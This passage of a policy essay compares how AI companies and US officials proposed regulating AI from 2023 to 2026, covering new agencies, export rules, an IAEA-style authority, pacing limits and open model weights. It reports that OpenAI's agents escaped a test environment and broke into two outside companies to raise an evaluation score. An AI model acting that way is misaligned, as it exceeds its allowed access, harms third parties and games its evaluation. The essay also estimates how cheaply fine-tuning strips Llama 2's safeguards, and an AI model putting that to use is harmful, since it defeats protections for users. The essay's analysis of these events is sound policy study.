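Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much ordinary commercial computing as well as the training of highly capable models. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

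Data-centre operators now have to know where their large customers, and those customers' parent companies, are headquartered. That is a customer check of a sort, and the licence affects data centres. But the licence depends on the customer's nationality, whereas Microsoft wanted to license data centres mainly for security and safety. Export compliance was the only condition it described as a possibility. Neither this rule nor the 2024 proposal requires safety brakes.

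Smith had already criticised Washington's reliance on export controls. In July 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk from Anthropic's Fable model, but found that an export control was the only regulatory tool it could use. He still thought the most capable models should be assessed before release.

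## A new agency or the existing regulators

The companies' clearest public disagreement in summer 2023 was over whether to create a new agency for AI. Sam Altman and Microsoft wanted one for the most capable models, while Google wanted Washington to regulate AI through existing agencies. Washington later used roughly Google's approach for rented chips, which the export-control office took on in 2026 because it could extend its existing powers to cover them.

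In the June 12 comment that Newsio quotes, Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to a "Department of AI". Under Google's approach, NIST or a similar body would advise the sectoral regulators.

### How the hub and spokes would work

NIST measures things and writes standards but has no power to punish anyone. In January 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. Under Google's plan, NIST might work out how to test whether a model treats two groups of loan applicants differently. A banking regulator would then decide how much difference the law allows and act against a bank that exceeded that limit.

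In its May white paper, Google also proposed requiring each regulator to explain in detail how its existing powers apply to AI, and how a company could use international standards, such as the ISO 42001 series, to show that a system complies. Regulators would also have to report regularly on "capacity gaps" that made it hard for companies to comply or for officials to supervise them. These reports would be a sensible way to find out that, say, the aviation regulator has too few AI specialists, but they would be less likely to reveal a danger that no regulator covers, because each would be reporting on its own field.

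In an interview with the Washington Post, Google's Kent Walker gave the main reason for relying on existing regulators. He said AI would affect so many sectors that the country needed "regulators who understand the unique nuances in each of those areas", as quoted in Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*. Google told NTIA that a new agency would write "upstream rules" that could not adapt to so many settings. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reports critics' argument that a healthcare provider and a transport company use AI so differently that a single agency would either spread itself too thin or write broad rules that suited neither.

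Walker's position was more flexible than the filing's. He told the Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator to license large language models, the kind behind chatbots, though he wanted the government to look at AI "more holistically". According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), he also thought the government would need technical experts who understood how the models worked.

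### How much the companies agreed on

Smith thought new rules for foundation models would be "best implemented by a new government agency", according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). But Microsoft argued that for applications built on these models, "we don't need new laws and regulations" in many areas. Its example was a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. Discrimination by race or gender is already illegal, and the bank cannot escape the law by blaming a machine. Microsoft also quoted with approval Google's recommendation, in a white paper published a week earlier, that governments direct sectoral regulators to update their oversight and apply their existing powers to AI.

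Microsoft also relied on NIST. It proposed an executive order requiring companies that sell critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they followed NIST's voluntary framework. A new office at NIST would provide guidance and encourage other agencies to adopt the framework, but NIST would not have to enforce the requirement.

OpenAI expected a mature regulatory system to have "both horizontal and vertical elements", meaning some rules for AI in every field and others for specific fields. Such a system could include both the sectoral regulators and the agency Altman wanted.

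Anthropic suggested that NTIA coordinate with NIST on setting standards, and that NIST might run the outside red teaming. Neither agency could stop a company from releasing a model, so the halt Anthropic proposed would have needed another regulator, which it did not name. In a memo to congressional appropriators about the 2024 budget, Anthropic also recommended a $15 million increase for NIST's AI work, about a ninth of the rental cost estimated earlier for a single 289-day training run.

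That left the question of who should act before a model had any particular use.

### Expertise, speed and enforcement

Google's case depends on the premise that knowing the field matters more than knowing the technology. That seems right for lending. A bank examiner knows which records to ask for and what an honest mistake looks like, and an AI specialist would take years to learn this. But somebody has to understand the model too, and in 2023 few people did. If 15 agencies each needed five specialists, the government would have to find 75, whereas a central team of 20 might serve all the agencies. Both designs include a central team, but they differ over whether it only gives advice or can also give orders.

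Existing regulators could start sooner, because a new agency needs an act of Congress, then staff, then rules. Even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was set up quickly, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. But after a new agency opens, it can examine each new model once on everyone's behalf, while under Google's plan a dozen regulators might each write their own guidance about it.

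The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried about a different delay. In its response to NTIA, it complained that regulators were treating new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent", and that costly certification would keep useful products from the public. This is an objection to approval before sale, which an existing agency can require just as well as a new one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done so with medicines for decades. R Street's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* nevertheless presents the objection as support for Google.

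NIST's lack of enforcement power is a more serious problem for Google's position. The Washington Examiner points out that Congress would have to give NIST more authority before NIST could make anyone follow its rules. Google could reply that enforcement is the regulators' job, and that companies may talk more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. That works if a regulator exists for the particular danger and chooses to take NIST's advice. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to take the lead because it oversees much of American commerce. The FTC has powers that NIST lacks, but it mostly uses them after a company has misled or harmed its customers.

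A single agency's mistake can also affect everyone. Suppose a reviewer misses a flaw one time in five. Three reviewers working independently would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). This favours having several regulators, but only if they work independently. If all three rely on the same NIST test, and the fault is in the test, they will all miss the flaw, and the chance of missing it rises back to about 20 per cent. Google's hub therefore has some of the same weakness as a new agency, although regulators in the field might notice the problem later.

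### One model and three users

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model. A bank uses it to recommend which mortgage applicants to approve, a hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first, and a hobbyist uses it at home for advice on altering bacteria with a mail-order kit.

| Stage or user | Google's hub and spokes | A new agency as well as existing regulators |
|---|---|---|
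| Before release | NIST can publish tests, but cannot hold the model back | The agency can refuse a licence or attach conditions |
| Bank | Banking regulators, with NIST's advice | Banking regulators |
| Hospital | The FDA, if the software counts as a medical device | The FDA, with the same limit |
| Hobbyist | Probably nobody, unless the hobbyist breaks a law | The agency, through the safeguards it required before release |

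The bank is the best example for Google's position because bank regulators already supervise lending and can order the bank to stop using the model. A new agency that had tested whether the model could help with weapons would know little about whether it was fair to loan applicants, so the bank's regulators would still have to do their work.

The hospital case is less straightforward, even though medicine is among the most heavily regulated fields. The FDA reviews some medical software much as it reviews other devices. But if the hospital's own staff built the tool by writing instructions for a general model, there may be no manufacturer for the FDA to deal with. NIST could advise the FDA on how to test such a tool but could not extend the FDA's authority to cover it. A new agency for highly capable models would not necessarily close this gap either.

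No regulator is responsible for the hobbyist, who has no customers or product. If the model gives dangerous advice, the best chance to prevent harm is before release, when the developer can still add safeguards. But none of the three uses exists at that point, so the banking regulator may not know about the model and the FDA has no device to examine. Under the 2023 proposals, only the agency that Altman and Microsoft wanted would clearly have had both the duty to review the model before release and the power to block it.

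Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to regulating AI separately. She agreed that AI systems should need some kind of certification before deployment, but thought the process should depend on "what the system is for", according to Newsio. She wanted the existing agencies to keep and assert their jurisdiction. This would suit the bank and probably the hospital. But a general chatbot has no single purpose to certify. A strict version of her rule would keep it off the market until its developer chose one, which is a tougher requirement than anything Google, OpenAI or Microsoft had proposed.

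### What NTIA concluded in 2024

Many of the organisations that wrote to NTIA wanted to combine a new agency with the existing regulators. Public Knowledge (2023), a consumer advocacy group, recommended relying on sectoral regulators to prevent immediate harms while building expertise in a central AI regulator, which could adapt as the technology changed. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a "meta-agency" that would write baseline safety rules and lend its experts to other agencies. The Future Society, a non-profit, warned that without rules across all sectors, developers of general-purpose systems might race to the bottom.

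In NTIA's March 2024 report, Goodman favoured combining the two. She saw a strong case for sectoral regulation because health, finance and transport each have risks that take specialist knowledge to recognise. But she noted that some sectoral bodies lacked enough AI expertise, and that some risks cross sectors, particularly those of foundation models and of specialised systems that people use in unintended settings. The report therefore recommended "horizontal capacity", meaning officials who can deal with AI across all fields.

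These officials would support the sectoral regulators and set common baseline requirements, with further duties for riskier systems. They might also keep a national database of AI accidents and help certify auditors. Another possible task is "pre-release review and certification" of high-risk systems or models, which goes well beyond the advice that Google wanted NIST to give.

Goodman did not say whether existing agencies or new bodies should do all this, the question on which the companies had disagreed. The capacity would be useful "wherever housed". An existing agency could collect accident reports without much difficulty, but holding back a model that failed its review would require legal authority, which NIST did not have. NTIA was closer to Microsoft, since it accepted that the government needed some capacity to regulate foundation models directly, but it left room for Google's preference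 about where to put that capacity.

### Overriding state laws

Congress did not create a new agency or strengthen NIST, and some states began to write their own rules. By March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, the companies were also asking Washington to address the states' rules.

Google still wanted "a risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). It also asked the federal government to override state AI laws with federal law, complaining of a "chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". TechTarget, which quoted the complaint, listed Colorado, California and Utah among the states that had already passed AI laws.

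OpenAI (2025) opened its submission of March 13 with President Trump's statement that American policy was to sustain the country's "global dominance" in AI. It argued that state laws got in the way of that goal, and warned that China would benefit from "American AI companies having to comply with overly burdensome state laws".

The companies' objection to a patchwork of state laws was reasonable for rules about releasing models. A developer can't practically train a different model for each state, so the state with the strictest release rules would in effect set the rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. If two states required incompatible safeguards, the developer might not be able to sell the model in both. The objection is weaker for rules about how models are used. A hospital chain already follows different state laws on medical records and staffing, and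 could probably follow different laws on AI.

Google's two requests together could also have left a gap, because no existing federal regulator had clear authority over the release of a general model. If Washington had overridden the state laws and passed no new federal one, the developer in the earlier example could have released its model under almost no binding rules until a bank or hospital began using it. OpenAI's position was similar, although in 2023 it had supported federal licences that would have filled this gap.

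Anthropic, by contrast, opposed a freeze on state laws in 2025, though its 2026 draft bill would have overridden some of them.

### Google's proposal in 2026

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a policy paper published in June 2026, kept part of the hub-and-spoke idea. For everyday AI, Google still wanted to rely on existing law, with some amendments, such as protections for children who use chatbots. For highly capable models, it now proposed a central body with power to make binding rules, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO).

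The FARO would be a private organisation, funded by the industry and run by a board of independent directors and company representatives. A government agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it and could veto its rules. Google argued that such a body could pay market salaries and so attract people who understand the technology, a reasonable answer to the shortage of experts in government.

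A company would become a member once it had developed a highly capable model. Google accepted 10^26 operations as an initial threshold, to be replaced promptly by a test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each member would then:

1. publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, safeguards, security measures and a plan for serious incidents;
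2. hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed that framework;
3. attest to the FARO, before releasing a substantially new model, that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly;
4. submit its models to audits of their actual safety, once the FARO had adopted standards for this.

This largely fills the gap in Google's 2023 plan, because a central body would begin its oversight before the hobbyist could get the model. At first, though, it would mostly check procedure, so a developer could pass its audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Google did not explain what the FARO could do to a member that released a model without proper safeguards, or whether it could forbid the release.

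Google compared the FARO to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can expel a firm, which generally ends its brokerage business with the public. If the FARO had the same power over AI developers, membership would work much like a licence. The American Medical Association, also on Google's list, is a poor comparison because membership is voluntary and state boards license doctors.

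The electricity industry may be the most useful precedent. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation grew out of a voluntary organisation, and Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, two years after a major blackout. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a similar path for AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). An industry-funded "Frontier AI Standards Body", under federal oversight, would test models before release. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and could later become binding. Testing the model itself would be a stronger check than asking whether a company had followed its own procedures.

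Google also asked Washington for less on state laws than it had in 2025. It wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring safety frameworks, and that the federal government should ultimately lead on national security. It wanted developers to give the government early access to models that advanced the state of the art in sensitive areas, as an executive order that month had outlined.

By August, the main dispute in Washington was about how much of this oversight should happen in public. The White House would not publish a model evaluation framework that it had gone over with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics feared officials were quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency, rather than the national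 security agencies, to oversee the most capable models, "where it can be seen and questioned".

The same objection partly applies to Google's FARO. Companies could fix problems before auditors finished their reports, and the FARO would receive the final versions in confidence. Google reasonably wanted to keep security weaknesses from attackers and trade secrets from competitors, but the FARO could publish a summary that left these out. Without one, the public would have to trust a body that the companies paid for and partly ran.

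## An international authority for superintelligence

No American agency could inspect a laboratory in London or Beijing. Microsoft hoped that other countries would also license highly capable models and recognise each other's decisions. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further and proposed an international authority over the most advanced AI projects, whichever country they were in. They made the proposal on May 22, 2023, six days after Altman testified before the Senate.

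They were concerned with "superintelligence", which OpenAI described as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that they did not define superintelligence further, so the forecast may describe superintelligence or only a stage before it.

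They gave no calculation for the ten years, only "the picture as we see it now", but they said that the cost of building such a system was falling every year and that the number of developers was rising rapidly. The forecast looks less far-fetched now. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). But mathematics is only one field, and no AI system yet does the work of a large corporation.

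### Limits on growth, inspectors and safety research

The three men first proposed that the leading developers coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit the growth of "AI capability at the frontier" to a certain rate per year.

A joint project would end the race among its members, but it would also give one organisation control of the most powerful AI. A limit on growth would leave the companies separate, and its effect would depend on whose growth counted. Suppose everyone could agree on a score for capability, the best model scored 100, and the limit was 20 per cent a year. If the limit applied to the best model anywhere, the ceiling for the next year would be 120, and a rival with a model at 80 could catch up by improving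 50 per cent. If it applied to each company separately, the rival could reach only 96 and the leader would keep its lead. The phrase "at the frontier" suggests the first version, which is less favourable to the leader, probably OpenAI in 2023.

No such score existed. METR's later measurements on software tasks suggest how strict a limit might have been. If developers had agreed in March 2025 to let the one-hour figure double once a year, the limit would have been about 3.2 hours by November 2026, far below the 27 hours METR reported on its harder tasks.

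OpenAI's leaders also thought the world would "eventually need something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency. An authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment, and require a certain level of security. They wanted it to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say.

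Finally, they wrote that somebody had to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which was still an open research question. Until researchers answered it, inspectors could check a developer's security and paperwork but not whether the model itself was under control.

### What the nuclear agency can and cannot do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their material and let inspectors verify it. Inspectors compare records with what they find, seal containers, install cameras, and take swabs that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

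OpenAI proposed an authority that would carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, and its suggestion to track compute and energy use resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium and plutonium. But the IAEA does not license reactors or order them to close, because national regulators do that, and its safety standards are mostly advisory. An authority that could restrict a model's deployment would therefore be considerably stronger than the IAEA, which OpenAI named as its example.

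The treaty also treats countries unequally. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not oblige them to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI treaty with the same terms would exempt the countries that already had the most advanced developers, which OpenAI's proposed authority most needed to cover.

### Uranium, chips and weights

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of looking for something scarce and physical. An AI inspectorate would have to rely on less convenient evidence.

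| What inspectors could check | What makes it useful | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | It is scarce and radioactive, and inspectors can weigh it | Small losses at a large plant |
| AI chips | Few factories make them, and inspectors can count them | What the chips are computing |
| Electricity | A big data centre cannot easily hide its demand | Whether the power goes to training or to serving customers |
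| Model weights | Inspectors can test the model itself | Copies, since a thief can leave the original in place |

The 10,000 chips in the earlier examples would draw about 14 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling. That is roughly the average demand of 12,000 American homes, enough for any electricity company to notice. This supports OpenAI's view that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way".

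Tracking computing and power use would become less effective over time. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and better engineering has not cut that amount a thousandfold, but the computing needed for a given AI capability does shrink. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a result that took 10,000 chips would take about 46 of the same chips three years later. Those chips would draw about 65 kilowatts, as much as an ordinary office building might use. Inspectors could still find the largest projects, but they would miss some of the people able to repeat what those projects had done three years earlier.

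SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) also contrasts enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine, with data centres, where outsiders see little of what happens inside. Access explains part of the difference, since enrichment plants were also closed to foreigners until governments agreed to open them. The harder problem is that a room full of chips looks much the same whatever the chips are doing, so inspectors would also need the operator's records and a way to check them.

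### From voluntary steps to international rules

OpenAI expected governments to take time to create the authority. In the meantime, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then put those parts into law. For example, developers might first agree to tell each other about large training runs and invite outside auditors. Congress might then require the notices and audits, and international inspectors would eventually check the American records for accuracy.

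Three weeks later, OpenAI supported licences and registration in its NTIA comment, which fit the national stage of this plan. The companies' July 2023 commitments at the White House fit the voluntary stage. By 2026 OpenAI was discussing an international body, although Congress had not passed the national law that was supposed to come first.

Under OpenAI's staged plan, countries could find out which tests worked before writing them into a treaty. But OpenAI named no date or event that would trigger the move from one stage to the next, and if only one company took the voluntary steps, it would bear costs that its competitors avoided.

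### Why not simply stop?

OpenAI's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI far more capable than people is conceivable within ten years.
2. It could threaten humanity's existence, so governments can't wait for a disaster before they act.
3. Preventing everyone from building it would be risky and very difficult.
4. Somebody will therefore probably build it.
5. So governments and developers should control how that happens, through coordination, inspection and research.

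The fourth step is implicit and rests on the third. OpenAI's leaders supported the third by citing superintelligence's enormous benefits, the falling cost of building it, the growing number of developers, and its place on the technological path the field was already following. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

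The same facts weaken the case for their own inspectorate. If training keeps getting cheaper and more people can do it, an authority will need more and more surveillance to find every project above its threshold. The best answer is that limiting a few large projects takes much less surveillance than banning a technology everywhere, and they did want to leave developers of less capable models alone. But this answer works only as long as a dangerous model needs a large data centre.

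The difficulty of stopping a technology permanently is also not an argument against delaying it. OpenAI's leaders seem to have accepted this, since a yearly limit on growth is a kind of delay. They did reject a permanent ban, partly because they expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world.

They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted they did not know how to arrange it. Brockman said that month that OpenAI was looking to Wikipedia for ideas, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*. But volunteers can correct an encyclopedia article after a mistake, while OpenAI's case for acting early was that some mistakes with superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

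### Objections

The nuclear precedent shows how weak enforcement can be. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The governments the inspectors warned had failed to stop the programme in 14 years. With AI they might have much less time, since the training run in the earlier examples takes 289 days. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution in 2026 advised the G7 governments to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

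Some countries might never join the authority. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 2023 post offered such countries no particular reason to sign. Altman gave them one in July 2026, when he proposed that an international forum make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. Under the nuclear treaty, countries similarly accept inspections and get help with civilian nuclear power. Altman's proposal would probably attract countries without advanced models of their own, but China has less need of American models.

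An authority for future systems might also draw attention away from harms that already exist, such as biased hiring software. OpenAI's leaders wrote that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too", but thought society's likely responses to them were adequate. People who have lost job offers because of faulty software may disagree. An international inspectorate would be the wrong body to help them, so present and future risks compete mainly for legislators' time.

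OpenAI was also in the awkward position of warning about a danger while building it. It replied that superintelligence would bring great benefits and that others would build it anyway. OpenAI was partly responsible for that competition, because the success of ChatGPT encouraged its rivals. The criticism continued in 2026. When OpenAI called for a body able to slow AI development, The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* noted that the demand was in tension with the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared Altman's worries to a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion.

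### Shared standards at the other companies

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were less ambitious about international cooperation. Microsoft wanted a voluntary G7 code and mutual recognition of safety evaluations, while Google wanted its Global Forum on AI and wider use of international technical standards. Anthropic's NTIA comment dealt mainly with American institutions, although it suggested tracking exports of model weights.

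Their proposals resemble aviation regulation more than nuclear safeguards. Countries agree on common rules for aircraft, but each country's own authority certifies the aircraft. A similar system for AI would be much easier to negotiate because no government would have to admit foreign inspectors. It would work if national authorities were competent and honest, but it would do little to stop a government from secretly helping its own developers break the rules.

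### Limiting the pace in 2026

In 2023 the other companies gave little support to the idea of limiting the growth of AI capability. The idea returned when AI began to speed up AI research. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had written the week before that slowing down would probably be good if the world could manage it.

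In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused model training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

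On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Sutskever, who by then led another company, Safe Superintelligence (Willison 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim but said it would be needed "at some point in the future", in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

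On September 6, 2026, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He thought the strongest argument for continuing quickly was that people would need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

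On September 12, Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development so that work on preventing risks could keep up with AI's capabilities. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. In November, Amodei set out legislation to achieve the slowdown.

Although the chief executives agreed, none of them could know from that how much to slow down, or when a competitor had done so. Altman took the matter to the UN Security Council on September 23. According to Stanciuc, he asked for common standards of testing and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, and said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

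OpenAI wanted the United States to lead this effort. That week it called for global technical standards, including some for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. ChinaTechNews asked in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) whether Beijing would trust Washington to define them. In May, OpenAI had supported Chinese membership of a US-led body, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), but China may be reluctant to join a rival's organisation because it has its own developers to protect.

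In July Altman had described the body as a forum to set standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. He still cited the IAEA as a model, alongside aviation safety and international finance, and said the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs". His description put more weight on standards, and less on inspectors and restrictions, than the 2023 post did.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman returned to the subject of their 2023 post. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, so it could advance quickly once they were ready or wait for years if they were not. The yearly growth limit suggested in 2023 would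 have let a developer keep improving an unsafe model as long as it did so slowly.

By then they also had a possible measure in perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Anthropic preferred to compare progress on several measures at once, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned that developers could game perplexity, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026).

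Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI still did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. That limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a real cost. But OpenAI made that decision itself, whereas the authority it had proposed in 2023 was meant to make such decisions for every developer.

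## Open release of model weights and Meta's position

Inspections, licences and safety brakes all depend on knowing who holds the model, but after an open release, anyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy. Of the five companies, only Meta had a strategy of publishing its main language models, and in 2023 it wanted Washington to let it continue.

### What a downloaded model allows

When people use a hosted chatbot, their questions go to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse a request, block an account or change the model at any time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't do any of these things or see the questions.

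People who download a model's weights can also fine-tune their copy. Developers can offer fine-tuning through their own servers, but Meta said in its March 2024 filing that having the weights is more flexible, costs less and gives users more control over their data. A hospital, for example, could adapt a model to its own records without sending them to another company.

The same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. Suppose someone fine-tunes the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens of examples in which a model answers questions it should refuse. By the rule given earlier, this takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7, or 4.2 × 10^18 operations, about 1/200,000 of the computing used to train the original. It would take one chip about three hours and cost about $6 at the rental price assumed earlier. A real attempt would probably include a few failed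 runs. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in October 2023 that they had removed the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 chat model with a single chip, for less than $200.

A developer can't undo an open release. It can take down its own copy and ask everyone else to delete theirs, but it can't check whether they have. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the unsafe one will ignore it. So before releasing the weights, the developer has to judge what people might do with them years later with tools that don't exist yet.

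Meta used the term "open source" loosely, because it published Llama 2's weights but not the training data, and its licence prohibited a range of harmful uses. Those prohibitions may restrain companies with lawyers, but they are unlikely to stop anonymous fraudsters.

### The leak and the senators' letter

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first model in the series, to researchers it approved. Within days, the full model was available on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

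On June 6, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. In the letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), they accepted that open models stop a few companies from dominating the field and help researchers find flaws. But they thought that, for the time being, developers could control centralised models better and respond faster to abuse. They gave the example of a request for a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote.

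That example is weak, since a fraudster can write such a note unaided. The senators' complaint about Meta's planning was stronger. Meta had relied on every approved researcher to keep the weights private, and the senators found no sign of a meaningful risk assessment in what it had published. They asked Meta nine questions, with answers due by June 15, including whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead and whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public.

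Meta does not appear to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat, which also quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Later that month VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a version of its model for commercial use. The senators had asked whether the leak had changed Meta's plans for sharing models, and in practice Meta answered by releasing a better model, Llama 2, more widely on July 18. It was free for research and most commercial purposes.

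Meta described more testing this time. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, told senators in September that a separate team had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 produce dangerous or toxic content, according to the official record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024). He also mentioned tests by friendly hackers at DEF CON, but the conference was about three weeks after the release, so anything the hackers found could be fixed only in later versions.

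### Who spoke for Meta

The best evidence of Meta's position is *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), a short speech he gave at a Senate forum on September 13 that Meta put on its website. Zuckerberg said that "we're not zealots about this" and that Meta did not publish everything. He thought openness was the responsible approach "based on where the technology is now".

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs, so his public arguments about AI policy count as the company's. In summer 2023 he argued for openness in a Financial Times article and in interviews around the release of Llama 2. The article is the better guide to Meta's position, because people speak more loosely in interviews.

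It is harder to tell when LeCun was speaking for Meta. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he wrote that his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies". When Senator Ron Wyden asked whether the company could support his bill on biased algorithms, LeCun agreed with the bill's principles and offered to put Wyden in touch with colleagues who dealt with legislation. But he told Senator Ossoff that making the basic technology open to make it safe was "also Meta's policy", so on that point he clearly spoke for the company. His predictions about when machines will match human intelligence were probably his own.

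### What Meta wanted from government

When Ossoff asked LeCun what he was proposing, LeCun said that open release should "certainly not be mandated" but should not be "regulated out of existence" either. He was referring to the basic models, and accepted that companies might keep products built on them private.

In his written testimony, LeCun also asked governments, especially democracies, to agree on common standards and focus on gaps in existing regulation. He said Meta would welcome working with regulators on transparency requirements, red-teaming standards and safety measures, and he called the White House's voluntary commitments a reasonable balance. When Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, asked whether companies should be trusted to do their own testing, LeCun replied "that's why we have regulations", and cited driver-assistance systems and software that reads medical images.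 Both are finished products, so his position was close to Google's view that rules should depend on how AI is used.

Neither he nor Zuckerberg asked for a licence, a new agency or a threshold. Meta mostly wanted the government to hold back. Meta left open whether the red-teaming standards should be binding. This matters because a binding standard could stop Meta from publishing a model that did not meet it.

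### More people looking for faults

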